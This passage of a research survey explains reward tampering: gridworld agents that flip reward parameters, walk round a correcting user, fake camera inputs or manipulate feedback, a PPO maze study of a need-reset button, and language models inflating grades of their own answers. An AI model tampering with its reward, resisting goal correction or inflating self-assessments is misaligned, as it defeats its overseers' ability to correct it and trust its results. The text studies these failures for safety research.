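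So uncertainty works when it covers the actual mistake, and a designer who thought of sign errors could include them. Carey answers that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that still works when the rest of the design is wrong.

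## A gridworld agent whose user can correct its goal

Carey's shutdown module would let a person stop a robot that has the wrong goal, but often the person would rather correct the goal and let the robot carry on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) analyses which kinds of agent would accept such a correction and which would resist it or tamper with their reward.

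The journal version of 2021, which they wrote with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, uses a small gridworld. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two reward parameters determine what each object there earns per step:

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either 1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. If the agent steps on that tile, the parameter's sign flips. A user who wants diamonds stands on another tile. When the agent visits the user, the diamond parameter becomes 1 and the rock parameter becomes −1. These values are reversed at the start, so rocks increase reward and diamonds reduce it.

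The designer intends the agent to pass the user, receive the correction and gather diamonds. The map has one diamond and two rocks. If all three fit in the goal area, the agent's maximum reward per step is as follows:

| What the agent does | θ_diamond | θ_rock | What it collects | Observed reward | Reward by the user's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | 1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
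| Walks round the user | −1 | 1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Steps on tiles until both parameters are 1 | 1 | 1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that learns all this will set both parameters to 1 and collect everything. The grid's rules allow this. It counts as tampering only because the designer treats the two parameters as specifying the goal, and expects the agent to leave their tiles alone and not avoid the user.

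### How an action reaches the reward

Everitt and Hutter represent this distinction with causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of what affects what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other events and diamonds for rewards. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and has a reason to do so only if its reward lies further downstream. A designer can therefore look for tampering by following the arrows from an action to a reward. In the gridworld there are two routes:

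action → objects in the goal area → reward

action → reward parameters → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the upper route. A remedy for tampering changes the agent's objective to remove the lower route.

If something affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, that route is harmless, because the agent's only motive is to make the thing more informative. Similarly, a traveller who wants to go north gains nothing by pushing the compass needle round, because the compass helps only by informing the traveller's next step.

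A route in the diagram shows only that tampering might benefit the agent. If every state already earned the maximum reward, for example, the agent would gain nothing by changing the parameters. The analysis also assumes that the agent understands the general structure of its surroundings. Everitt and Hutter use the analysis to predict what very capable agents would do, and accept that a real system's behaviour also depends on its training method, its data and chance.

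### Three things to tamper with

The 2019 version distinguishes three kinds of reward tampering:

- **Tampering with the reward function.** Some Super Mario games have a bug that lets a player run any program by making the right series of moves. An agent could in principle use it to redefine the score.
- **Tampering with the feedback that trains the function.** If a system learns its reward function from a user's ratings, the agent could stop the user from giving ratings or manipulate the user into giving better ones.
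- **Tampering with the function's inputs.** A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

The journal version treats corrupting the feedback as part of the first problem, because an agent that does this also changes the function it ends up with.

A numerical example of feedback tampering has an expert, who tells the truth, and a fool, who always says "rock". The expert has told the agent that the user wants diamonds. The agent can now act twice, and each time it can look for a diamond, which works one time in four, collect a rock, which always works, or ask the fool. It earns a reward of 1 each time it collects the object named in the latest feedback.

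If the agent looks for diamonds twice, it expects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it asks the fool and then collects a rock, it gets 0 + 1 = 1. An ordinary agent therefore asks the fool, and the advantage of doing so grows with the number of actions. With 101 actions, it would earn about 25 by looking for diamonds and 100 by asking the fool and then collecting rocks.

### Scoring plans with the current reward function

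The remedy changes one subscript in the agent's objective. Suppose the agent chooses an action at step k. Let sₜ be the state of the world at a later step t, and θₜ the reward parameters in force at that step.

- ordinary agent: maximise Σₜ R(sₜ; θₜ)
- current-function agent: maximise Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ)

The ordinary agent scores each future state with the reward function it will have when it gets there, while the other agent scores every state with the one it has now, as in premise 4 of the argument against wireheading. Everitt and Hutter call this second approach current-RF (reward function) optimisation, and credit Schmidhuber as perhaps the first to propose it, for his Gödel machine.

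The route through the parameters disappears from the diagram because only the parameters at step k count, and they were set before the agent chose. The agent might score higher if its present function were different, but no action can change that function retroactively. In the example with the fool, the agent scores both plans by the expert's "diamond". Asking the fool and collecting a rock is now worth 0, so the agent looks for diamonds.

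To plan this way, the agent must be able to calculate the reward its reward function would give in a state it has only imagined. An ordinary learner sees only the rewards it receives. Designers can often give the agent access to the reward function, because it is usually a program on a nearby computer. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the method is easiest to apply when the agent knows its reward function.

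Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a variant of the gridworld whose reward function starts out correct. Diamonds earn reward, but the agent can push a word on the grid so that rocks earn it instead, and there are more rocks than diamonds. An ordinary agent quickly learned to push the word and earned more reward than the current-function agent, which left the word alone and collected many more diamonds.

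The current-function agent in this experiment learned two estimates, one of how many rocks it would bring to the goal area and one of how many diamonds. At each step it followed whichever estimate matched the word on the grid. This method removed the motive for tampering, but the agent could still change the function by pushing the word accidentally, and it would then start collecting rocks.

This was an easy test because the designers told the agent which part of the grid described its reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) hope that REALab, a test platform that does not assume secure feedback, can serve as a "unit test" for tampering incentives.

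### Accepting or resisting the user's correction

In the gridworld with the user, the reward function starts out wrong, so an agent that scores plans with its current reward function starts by pursuing rocks. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, who corrects the function, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. Researchers call this reversal time inconsistency (TI).

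Everitt and Hutter compare two agents that handle changes to their reward function differently. A TI-considering agent, like the realistic chess machine, predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at the time. A TI-ignoring agent, like the ignorant chess machine, plans as if it would follow its current reward function forever.

Suppose the direct route to the objects passes the user and would leave the agent 50 steps with the objects in place. Going around the user takes four more steps. Under the agent's current function, two rocks are worth 2 per step and the diamond is worth −1.

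| Route | Value to the TI-considering agent | Value to the TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Past the user | 50 × (−1) = −50 | 50 × 2 = 100 |
| Round the user | 46 × 2 = 92 | 46 × 2 = 92 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that visiting the user would lead it to collect the diamond, which its current function penalises, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the shorter route. The user then corrects its function, and it gathers the diamond.

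The TI-considering agent meets every condition that the argument against wireheading places on its reasoning. Its goal is about the world, its predictions are correct, and it scores plans with its current function. It avoids both the parameter tiles and the user because changing a parameter would make its later actions serve its current goal less well. It treats a fault that corrupts the goal the same way as a designer who repairs it, because both lower the predicted number of rocks. Only premise 3 is false, since the written goal is not the intended one, and the agent's good reasoning then protects the mistake. By the user's standard, this agent earns −2 per step, which is worse than the −1 earned by the ordinary agent that tampers.

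The TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction only because it plans on a false assumption. It chose its route for the sake of 100 points' worth of rocks that it will never collect. Better foresight about its own behaviour would turn it into the agent that avoids the user. The remaining route in the TI-considering agent's diagram shows why:

action → reward parameters → agent's later actions → objects in the goal area → reward

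The compass rule does not apply to this route, because the later decisions it passes through may serve a different goal from the present one. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if the parameters did not affect its later actions.

The training method may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring. Everitt and Hutter cite evidence that some versions of SARSA, which learns an action's value assuming the agent will keep behaving as it does now, tend to produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may naturally produce TI-ignoring ones.

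### What indifference leaves out

Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent would also maintain the user's ability to do so, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. It would also avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to.

The TI-ignoring agent is only weakly corrigible. It visits the user because the user happens to stand in its path. If the user stood two steps to one side, the agent would walk past and gather rocks, because it gains nothing from being corrected. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from faults.

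The agent also doesn't allow for corrections that will come too late. Everitt and Hutter imagine a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The user wants only a million diamonds, but the process will make ten million, and each extra diamond harms the user as much as each of the first million helps. The process is worth ten million under the agent's current function, so the agent starts it, and would do so even if it could predict the update that will follow. The total value to the user is 1 − 9 = −8 million.

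In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) make a similar point about a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward is badly written. Correcting the reward afterwards does not repair the equipment. Their agent balances its main reward against preserving its ability to pursue a set of other reward functions. It behaved cautiously but effectively even when they generated those other functions at random, so the designer does not need to know the right goal in advance.

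A designer who can foresee the correction can instead write it into the agent's reward function. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent in a simulated car factory that builds petrol cars until somebody presses a button, and electric cars afterwards. The agent protects both the part of its reward function that applies before the press and the part that applies after, and it blocks physical processes that might corrupt either part. It ignores changes that would not affect what it builds. This design combines protection with correction, but only for a correction that the designer specified beforehand.

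### When the current function gives a reason to change itself

The results about the two agents hold only under certain conditions. Some of these conditions resemble Omohundro's unusual cases in which an agent benefits from changing its own goal.

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
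- **The function scores states of the world.** It gives no credit for what the function itself will later be.
- **The function carries no information about what will happen next.** Otherwise a TI-considering agent might alter it just to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

The last condition is unnecessary for a TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if it would never see its later reward functions. Everitt and Hutter concede that many real systems will not fully meet these conditions and recommend judging each case separately.

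They also assume that time passes in steps that the agent cannot alter. An agent that could alter them might speed them up when its reward was high and slow them down when it was low, raising its total reward without changing the function.

### Fake diamonds on the camera

Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its inputs. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and Everitt and Hutter compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens.

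The agent earns 1 per step if it pushes the map's only real diamond into the goal area, and 4 if it tapes four fakes to its lens and walks there. The current-function agent compares these options using its present function, which counts diamonds in the picture, so it chooses the fakes. Taping them on doesn't change the function, so the agent has no change to reject.

The same trick is hard to repeat with the camera. The reward function is a program, so the agent can run it on imagined cases. To score its plans with the camera as it is now, the agent would need to know how the state of the world determines the camera image. That link is complicated and mostly outside the designer's control, so the designer can't simply give it to the agent.

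The agent has some reason to keep its camera's view clear, because it needs the camera to find its way. That reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera, which the agent can cover without blinding itself.

A reward function that takes in the whole history of actions and observations could solve the problem in principle. It might give reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right to push the diamond into place and then stops. But a designer who could write down the correct moves would not need a reward. Such a function also gives no protection against an agent that replaces it, because the original then no longer determines the reward.

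### Rewards for what the agent believes

The more practical proposal is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, as Hibbard suggested with model-based utility. An agent that plans ahead already keeps a summary of its history, called a belief state, which it uses to predict what it will see next. If this summary includes where the real diamonds are, the reward function can count them. The agent then gets a reward of 1 for pushing the diamond and 0 for taping up the fakes.

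The agent in the gridworld has good reason to keep track of the real diamond. Its view starts out clear, and if it tries to add a fifth fake picture, all the fakes come off. The agent can predict what it will see then only if its model records what is behind the pictures.

Everitt and Hutter argue, much as Dewey did, that such an agent would not edit its memory to make itself believe that the goal area was full of diamonds, because its current model predicts that the edit would not move any diamonds. This reasoning protects the agent as a whole, but not necessarily its parts. Developers often train one component to choose actions that a separate world model rates highly, and that component may learn to choose actions that the model rates too highly. Everitt and Hutter consider this less dangerous than other kinds of tampering because it usually just makes the system ineffective.

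The harder requirement is that the reward function read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores its belief about a diamond as two numbers, and the function takes the first as the probability that the diamond is in the goal area. If the agent is 90 per cent sure the diamond is there, it stores (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the agent may store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The function then reads 10 per cent, so the agent scores higher by taking the diamond out of the goal area.

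Time inconsistency therefore arises again, now because the predictive model can change. A TI-considering agent has a reason to prevent changes to its model, or to ensure that each comes with a matching change to the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent does not resist these changes, so its designer has to keep the reward function consistent with the model. The agent's beliefs are also limited to the information in its history. If nothing it ever observes depends on whether the task is complete, there is no reason for its beliefs to record completion.

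### When the goal is whatever a person wants

A function that counts diamonds is easy to write, but for most tasks the designer would rather refer to a person and have the agent do what that person wants. *The Pointers Problem* notes that this approach is attractive because the agent's value function could be much simpler than a human's.

Scoring plans with the current reward function solves what *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls the "easy problem of wireheading". The "stable pointers to value" section of *Embedded Agency* deals with the harder problem of what that function should refer to.

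If the function refers to what a certain person wants, the agent can succeed by changing what that person wants. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking more of it.

Suppose the function scores the share of a person's wishes that come true. The person has ten wishes, and the agent can fulfil six of them, for a score of 0.6. After taking the drug, the person would have a single wish, which the agent could always fulfil, for a score of 1. The agent uses its current function throughout and doesn't need to alter it, because the function already refers to whatever the person will want at the time. Like the editable parameters in the gridworld, the person is the part of the world that determines what earns reward.

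*Embedded Agency* sums up the pattern as "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". A stable pointer would refer to what people value without giving the agent a reason for such hacking. Tying the goal to the person's present wishes removes the motive to supply the drug, but the agent would then keep serving those wishes after the person changed their mind for good reasons. The agent also has to identify people correctly. If its recogniser is accurate only most of the time, the agent might do best by pleasing something the recogniser mistakes for a person.

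One alternative is to make the person more capable, which reduces the need for a successor with its own goals. In a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a system simulates the original agent many times in a large tree, and each copy works on part of a problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that the original agent must know how to divide problems without setting off a powerful search for solutions that only look good.

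### Goals that the agent cannot influence

Everitt and Hutter describe two designs intended to let the agent's actions reveal its goal but not determine it. Armstrong and colleagues call this condition uninfluenceable.

The first is direct learning, a form of value learning in which the agent has no editable reward function. It learns about the intended one from what the user says or does:

user's feedback → agent's later actions → objects in the goal area → reward

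The agent's later actions serve the same goal as its present ones, so the compass rule applies and the agent's only motive is to make the feedback more informative. In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can, even if that requires a detour.

To do this, the agent needs to know how feedback depends on the intended goal. It never observes the intended goal, so it cannot learn this rule from experience and the designer has to supply it. If the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, an agent with a correct rule knows that the fool says "rock" in either case, so it learns nothing from him and asks the expert. If the designer has listed the fool as truthful, the agent may ask him and then gather rocks, which is wrong for half of all users. An agent that deliberately deceived itself would reach the same result, although this one did not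 intend to.

Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. This assumption does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. Someone who has taken the drug rationally asks for more, and an agent built on this assumption could take the request as evidence that the person wanted the drug all along. Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval doesn't need this assumption, but it only handles certain kinds of corruption.

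In the second design, the agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, harmless policy had chosen the actions instead. In the gridworld, this policy might walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user sets the parameters, it can predict that the user would set them to reward diamonds under this policy. It therefore gathers diamonds regardless of the actual parameters on the grid. It gains nothing by drugging the user, because the user would not have been drugged under the harmless policy.

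This agent can learn how people give feedback by watching them, if that process is stable and would work the same way in the imagined history. But it may disregard a real correction, such as an order to keep away from vases after it breaks one, because under the harmless policy it would have broken nothing and the user would not have given the order.

In both designs, the agent plans for corrections before they arrive. For example, an agent that expects the user to want no more than a million diamonds will not start a process that makes ten million. Both designs can also require a great deal of computation, and they give the agent an incentive to learn more about what the user prefers. Everitt and Hutter warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to find out.

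They therefore suggest combining such learning with the indifference of the TI-ignoring agent. The agent would learn about its goal and plan for what it expects to learn, but would ignore the possibility that somebody might change the learning process. If the interrogations began, the user could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no motive to resist. The user would still have to notice the problem in time, and the current reward function would have to be worth keeping.

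## A maze agent that resets its own needs although solving the maze pays more

Everitt and Hutter's diagrams predict what a very capable agent would do with a given reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error may do something else. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied this difference with small simulated agents in two mazes. The agents earned one reward for solving the maze and another for relieving three internal needs, and some had a button that reset the needs. The agents with the button almost never learned to solve the maze, even though solving it gave more reward than the button ever could.

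### Two mazes and three needs

In the first maze, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In the second, KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. It earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/T if it succeeds at step t out of a possible T, and 0 if it fails, so a quick solution earns nearly 1.

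The agent also has a need to explore, a need to grasp and a need to open, each a number from 0 to 1. All three start at 0.5 and grow by a fixed amount at every step. A view that is new in that episode lowers the explore need by 0.1. Picking up an object can bring the grasp need down to 0, and unlocking or opening a door does the same for the open need. The agent's total drive, D, and its needs reward are:

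D = explore² + grasp² + open²

needs reward at step t = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

For example, if the agent picked up the key on its first step, the grasp need would fall from 0.5 to 0 and the agent would earn slightly less than 0.25, because its other needs would grow during that step.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In the runs with the button, this action sets all three needs to 0, which is a form of input tampering.

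Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent acts for a while under its current policy, then estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. PPO makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

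### Why the needs reward cannot exceed 0.75

The needs reward for a whole episode is a sum in which almost everything cancels:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The drive can't be negative, so the total reward is at most D₀, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent can't exceed this limit by pressing the button repeatedly, because whenever its needs grow, it loses exactly as much reward as it will gain by relieving them again.

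Metoyer's agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but this does not raise the limit. For an episode of two steps, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) = D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γD₂

Both subtracted terms are at least 0, and the same holds for longer episodes. An agent that never solves the maze therefore earns at most 0.75.

An agent that solves the maze can earn about twice as much as one that only resets its needs. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step, and the agent presses the button once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, the median length of the shortest solutions in DoorKey. Each need is then at most 17/160, or about 0.11, so the final drive is at most 0.03 and the needs reward is at least 0.71. The task reward is 0.97, so the agent earns at least 1.68 in total before discounting.

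Metoyer compared such routes with the limit on 200 layouts of each maze. In the settings with a button, the best route with one or two presses always earned at least 1.46 after discounting. Metoyer never combined the button with the fastest growth rate, 1/20. At that rate, the shortest route in DoorKey earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again on the way brought the return to at least 0.97 on every layout.

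The best possible policy, calculated exactly on a smaller grid without the explore need, pressed once if the needs grew by 1/160 per step and twice if they grew by 1/40. It went to the goal in both cases. The presses raised its total by only 0.012 and 0.048, respectively. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore tamper a little and still do its task.

### What the agents learned

Each run lasted two million steps, and Metoyer counted it as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training. Some runs used normalisation, a common adjustment to PPO. For each small batch of experience, it rescales PPO's estimates of how good the actions were.

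| Maze | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Runs solved with the button | Runs solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents with the button solved the maze in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. Agents with the button picked up the key in at least 73 per cent of episodes but opened the door in no more than 17 per cent. Their episodes usually lasted almost the full 640 steps.

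These agents acted almost at random rather than pressing the button obsessively. Entropy, a measure of randomness, is 1.946 for an agent that picks evenly among seven actions, and the medians for the four groups with the button in DoorKey were between 1.84 and 1.94. An agent that picked evenly would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 or 10 per cent at the slower growth rate, and on 19 or 27 per cent at the faster rate. Metoyer concludes that it is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

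Nearly random behaviour was enough to keep the agents' needs low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum needs reward, but less than half the total reward earned by the best routes that solved the maze.

Agents without the button sometimes missed the better policy too. In DoorKey with normalisation on, 9 of 20 agents whose needs grew by 1/40 per step ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. At 1/30, 18 of 20 did. Each pick-up earns a reward by relieving the grasp need, but the other two needs keep growing, so these agents lost reward over the whole episode. If those two needs reach 1 by the end, the needs reward for the episode is at most 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. In KeyCorridor, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but they later stopped and solved the maze.

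### A needs signal that did more harm than good

In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents with only the task reward solved the maze in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs reward, with growth of 1/160, raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the button as well cut it to 1 of 20. A signal that the agent could satisfy by itself was therefore worse than no signal. With normalisation off, agents with only the task reward solved the maze in none of 20 runs, so the same comparison is uninformative. In KeyCorridor, agents with only the task reward solved the maze in all 20 runs.

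Charging for each press restored the task. The table covers DoorKey with growth of 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The trained agents stopped most of their pressing at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, and Metoyer did not test any values in between. An agent that acts at random for 640 steps presses about 91 times, so it would lose about 0.9 at a penalty of 0.01 and 9 at a penalty of 0.1. The larger loss is many times the 0.75 available from the needs reward, which probably explains why PPO learned to avoid the button. The agents still learned more slowly than those that had no button.

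### Which results Metoyer predicted

Metoyer wrote down predictions and statistical tests before each of four rounds of experiments. These covered the comparisons of solved runs, the effect of the charges and the randomness of the policies, and the small-grid calculation was also planned. The proof of the 0.75 limit, the comparison of routes on 200 layouts and the replays of trained agents came after the experiments. The timing matters little for the proof, since it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but the replays are only descriptive.

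Of the 23 hypotheses, 14 held up and 9 did not. Metoyer had expected agents to keep tampering at a charge of 0.1 and to solve the maze in about 3 of 20 runs, but they solved it in all 20. Another failed hypothesis was that agents drop and pick up the key out of a habit they form before first finding the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have made this less common, but 10 of 20 still did it, compared with 9 of 20 without the change.

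Metoyer also expected many agents with the button to learn part of the task and then lose it. Almost all of them reached the goal at least once, typically after about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had shown real progress first. Most agents reached the goal by chance and never learned to return to it.

### Why the learner misses the better policy

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent with a button already collects most of the available needs reward, so what an agent learns from the needs signal is mostly when to press. Each press also brings an immediate reward, while the goal reward is rare. With normalisation on, the frequent relief may set the scale PPO uses to measure an occasional success.

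Pressing the button also removes the guidance from the needs signal. At the start of an episode, picking up the key earns about 0.25. Seven steps after a press, with growth of 1/160, the grasp need is 0.04 and picking up the key earns about 0.002. This loss of guidance can't fully explain the poor results, because agents with no needs signal did much better than those with the button. Competition between relief and the goal reward could account for the rest, but we can't tell from the runs without normalisation, since agents with only the task reward failed there too.

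Theoretical work on similar training methods shows that a learner can miss the policy that earns the most. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a learner that chooses one output at a time. In their simplest case, training raises or lowers the score behind each output's probability at a rate of

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

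Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.46. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.001 × 1.46, or about 0.0015, and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.26, or about 0.38. Training raises the mediocre output's score about 260 times as fast, even though its reward is lower. Shang and colleagues proved that the learner can stay with a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if the best one is rare enough at the start.

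Metoyer's agents did not settle on one mediocre behaviour, so the theorem does not describe them exactly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) may describe them better. It proves that training is slow when the reward varies little across a learner's initial behaviours, however accurate the reward is. With the button, almost any behaviour earns nearly the same needs reward. Both results concern simpler settings than a maze, but the pattern also appears in language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how these models may learn to format their answers correctly long before the answers are right.

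### The premise that fails

The mazes test premise 5, that an agent chooses by scoring predicted futures. A PPO agent's policy is a network that turns its current view and needs into probabilities for the seven actions. The agent also learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. PPO uses this estimate to adjust the policy during training, but the agent does not use it to compare a future in which it walks to the goal with one in which it keeps pressing.

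Premise 1 fails too, because part of the reward depends on numbers the agent can reset without doing anything in the maze. But an agent that maximised the total reward would make only one or two presses. The mazes went unsolved because the learner did not find the policy with the highest total reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training with reward need not make a system seek reward, when the training method is PPO or something similar. Turner accepts that an agent that happens to press a reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button away until the agent can predict what pressing it will do. Metoyer's agents had the button from their first step. At the slower growth rate with normalisation on, their pressing rose to about 25 per cent of steps early in training, then fell to 6 per cent.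 Reinforcement of early presses may therefore explain the beginning of training better than the end.

### The noisy television

Researchers had seen a similar failure with rewards for curiosity. A common version rewards the agent for errors in predicting what it will see next. As the agent gets to know a place, its errors shrink and it moves on. But nobody can predict a television that shows random channels, so the agent keeps earning reward by watching it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

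In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a nine-room maze where the only task reward was 1 point for reaching the last room. Agents trained with PPO never found the goal with this reward alone, but usually learned to reach it every time when a curiosity reward was added. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

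The television and the reset button both let an agent produce reward unrelated to the task, but a curiosity reward has no limit like Metoyer's 0.75. If changing the channel earned 0.01 per step, an agent could collect 10 points in 1,000 steps, compared with one point for the goal. Even a perfect maximiser might then stay with the television, so the television experiment does not show whether the reward or the learner was at fault, which Metoyer's limit makes it possible to determine.

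The television still distracts agents trained with newer methods. In one test from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), adding a television lowered the success rate of PPO with a novelty reward by about 11 per cent. The agent spent two to four times as long in the television room as an agent trained with another method, even after it had found the goal.

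*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for its errors. The agent then earns nothing by watching the random channels if its error on them is as large after an update as before. The agent in AIXIjs that valued changes in its beliefs ignored noise for much the same reason. Hou and colleagues found that their agents explored more of a maze than agents with existing curiosity rewards, but they still describe robust exploration near a noisy television as an open problem.

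### What a planner might do in the same maze

Metoyer tested one learning method in two small mazes, and nearly every run used the same settings apart from normalisation. One setting rewards the agent slightly for acting at random. The trained agents still acted almost at random, so a different value for this setting might change the result. The button was also always within reach, which may not be true of a real system.

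The experiments cannot show that a system that plans would fail in the same way. The small-grid calculation is a simple planner, since it uses an exact model of the maze to work out the consequences of every action, and it solved the maze at every charge. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, so a planner that built a model from the same experience might have learned that the goal gave more reward and how to get back to it.

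Whether it would do so depends on how well it learned the model and how far ahead it could plan, and Metoyer tested neither. The limit of 0.75 also protects a planner only because solving the maze is worth more than that. If solving the maze were worth at most 0.01, a planner with an accurate model might still solve it, because it could collect both rewards. But if pressing the button prevented it from reaching the goal, it would press the button instead.

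## Language models that can state the intended task and still game the score

Metoyer's agents began with no knowledge of keys, doors or goals. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it can often say what its designer wants. In the expected-utility formula, this knowledge is part of the world model, B. The knowledge keeps the language model from gaming its score only if whatever ranks its options also favours what the designer wants.

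### A model that grades its own answers

Some training methods use a language model's own judgement of its work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, asked when this gives a model a reason to inflate its grades. They start with a general proof about an agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. It assumes that:

- a tampering action always earns 1, whatever the state of the world
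- ordinary work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1
- the agent can tamper at any time.

Tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total, where γ is the discount factor. A step of work earns at most r, so working for one step is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), even if the best possible future follows. Tampering is therefore worth at least 1 − r more. If r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, tampering is worth 10 and working for one step is worth at most 9.8.

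A self-grading model writes an answer, gives it a grade from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. As with the chess machine that scored its register, the reward does not depend on the work itself, so nonsense graded 1 earns as much as a correct answer graded 1. The proof shows that inflated grades earn more reward than honest ones, but not that the model will stop doing the task.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model's own grade set its reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the third, the model gave no grade and the outside measure set the reward.

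When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so control of the reward added about 0.37.

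Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the outside measure. It compares the words of a summary with those of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was close to zero or negative when the grade did not affect the reward. When the grade did affect the reward, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20.

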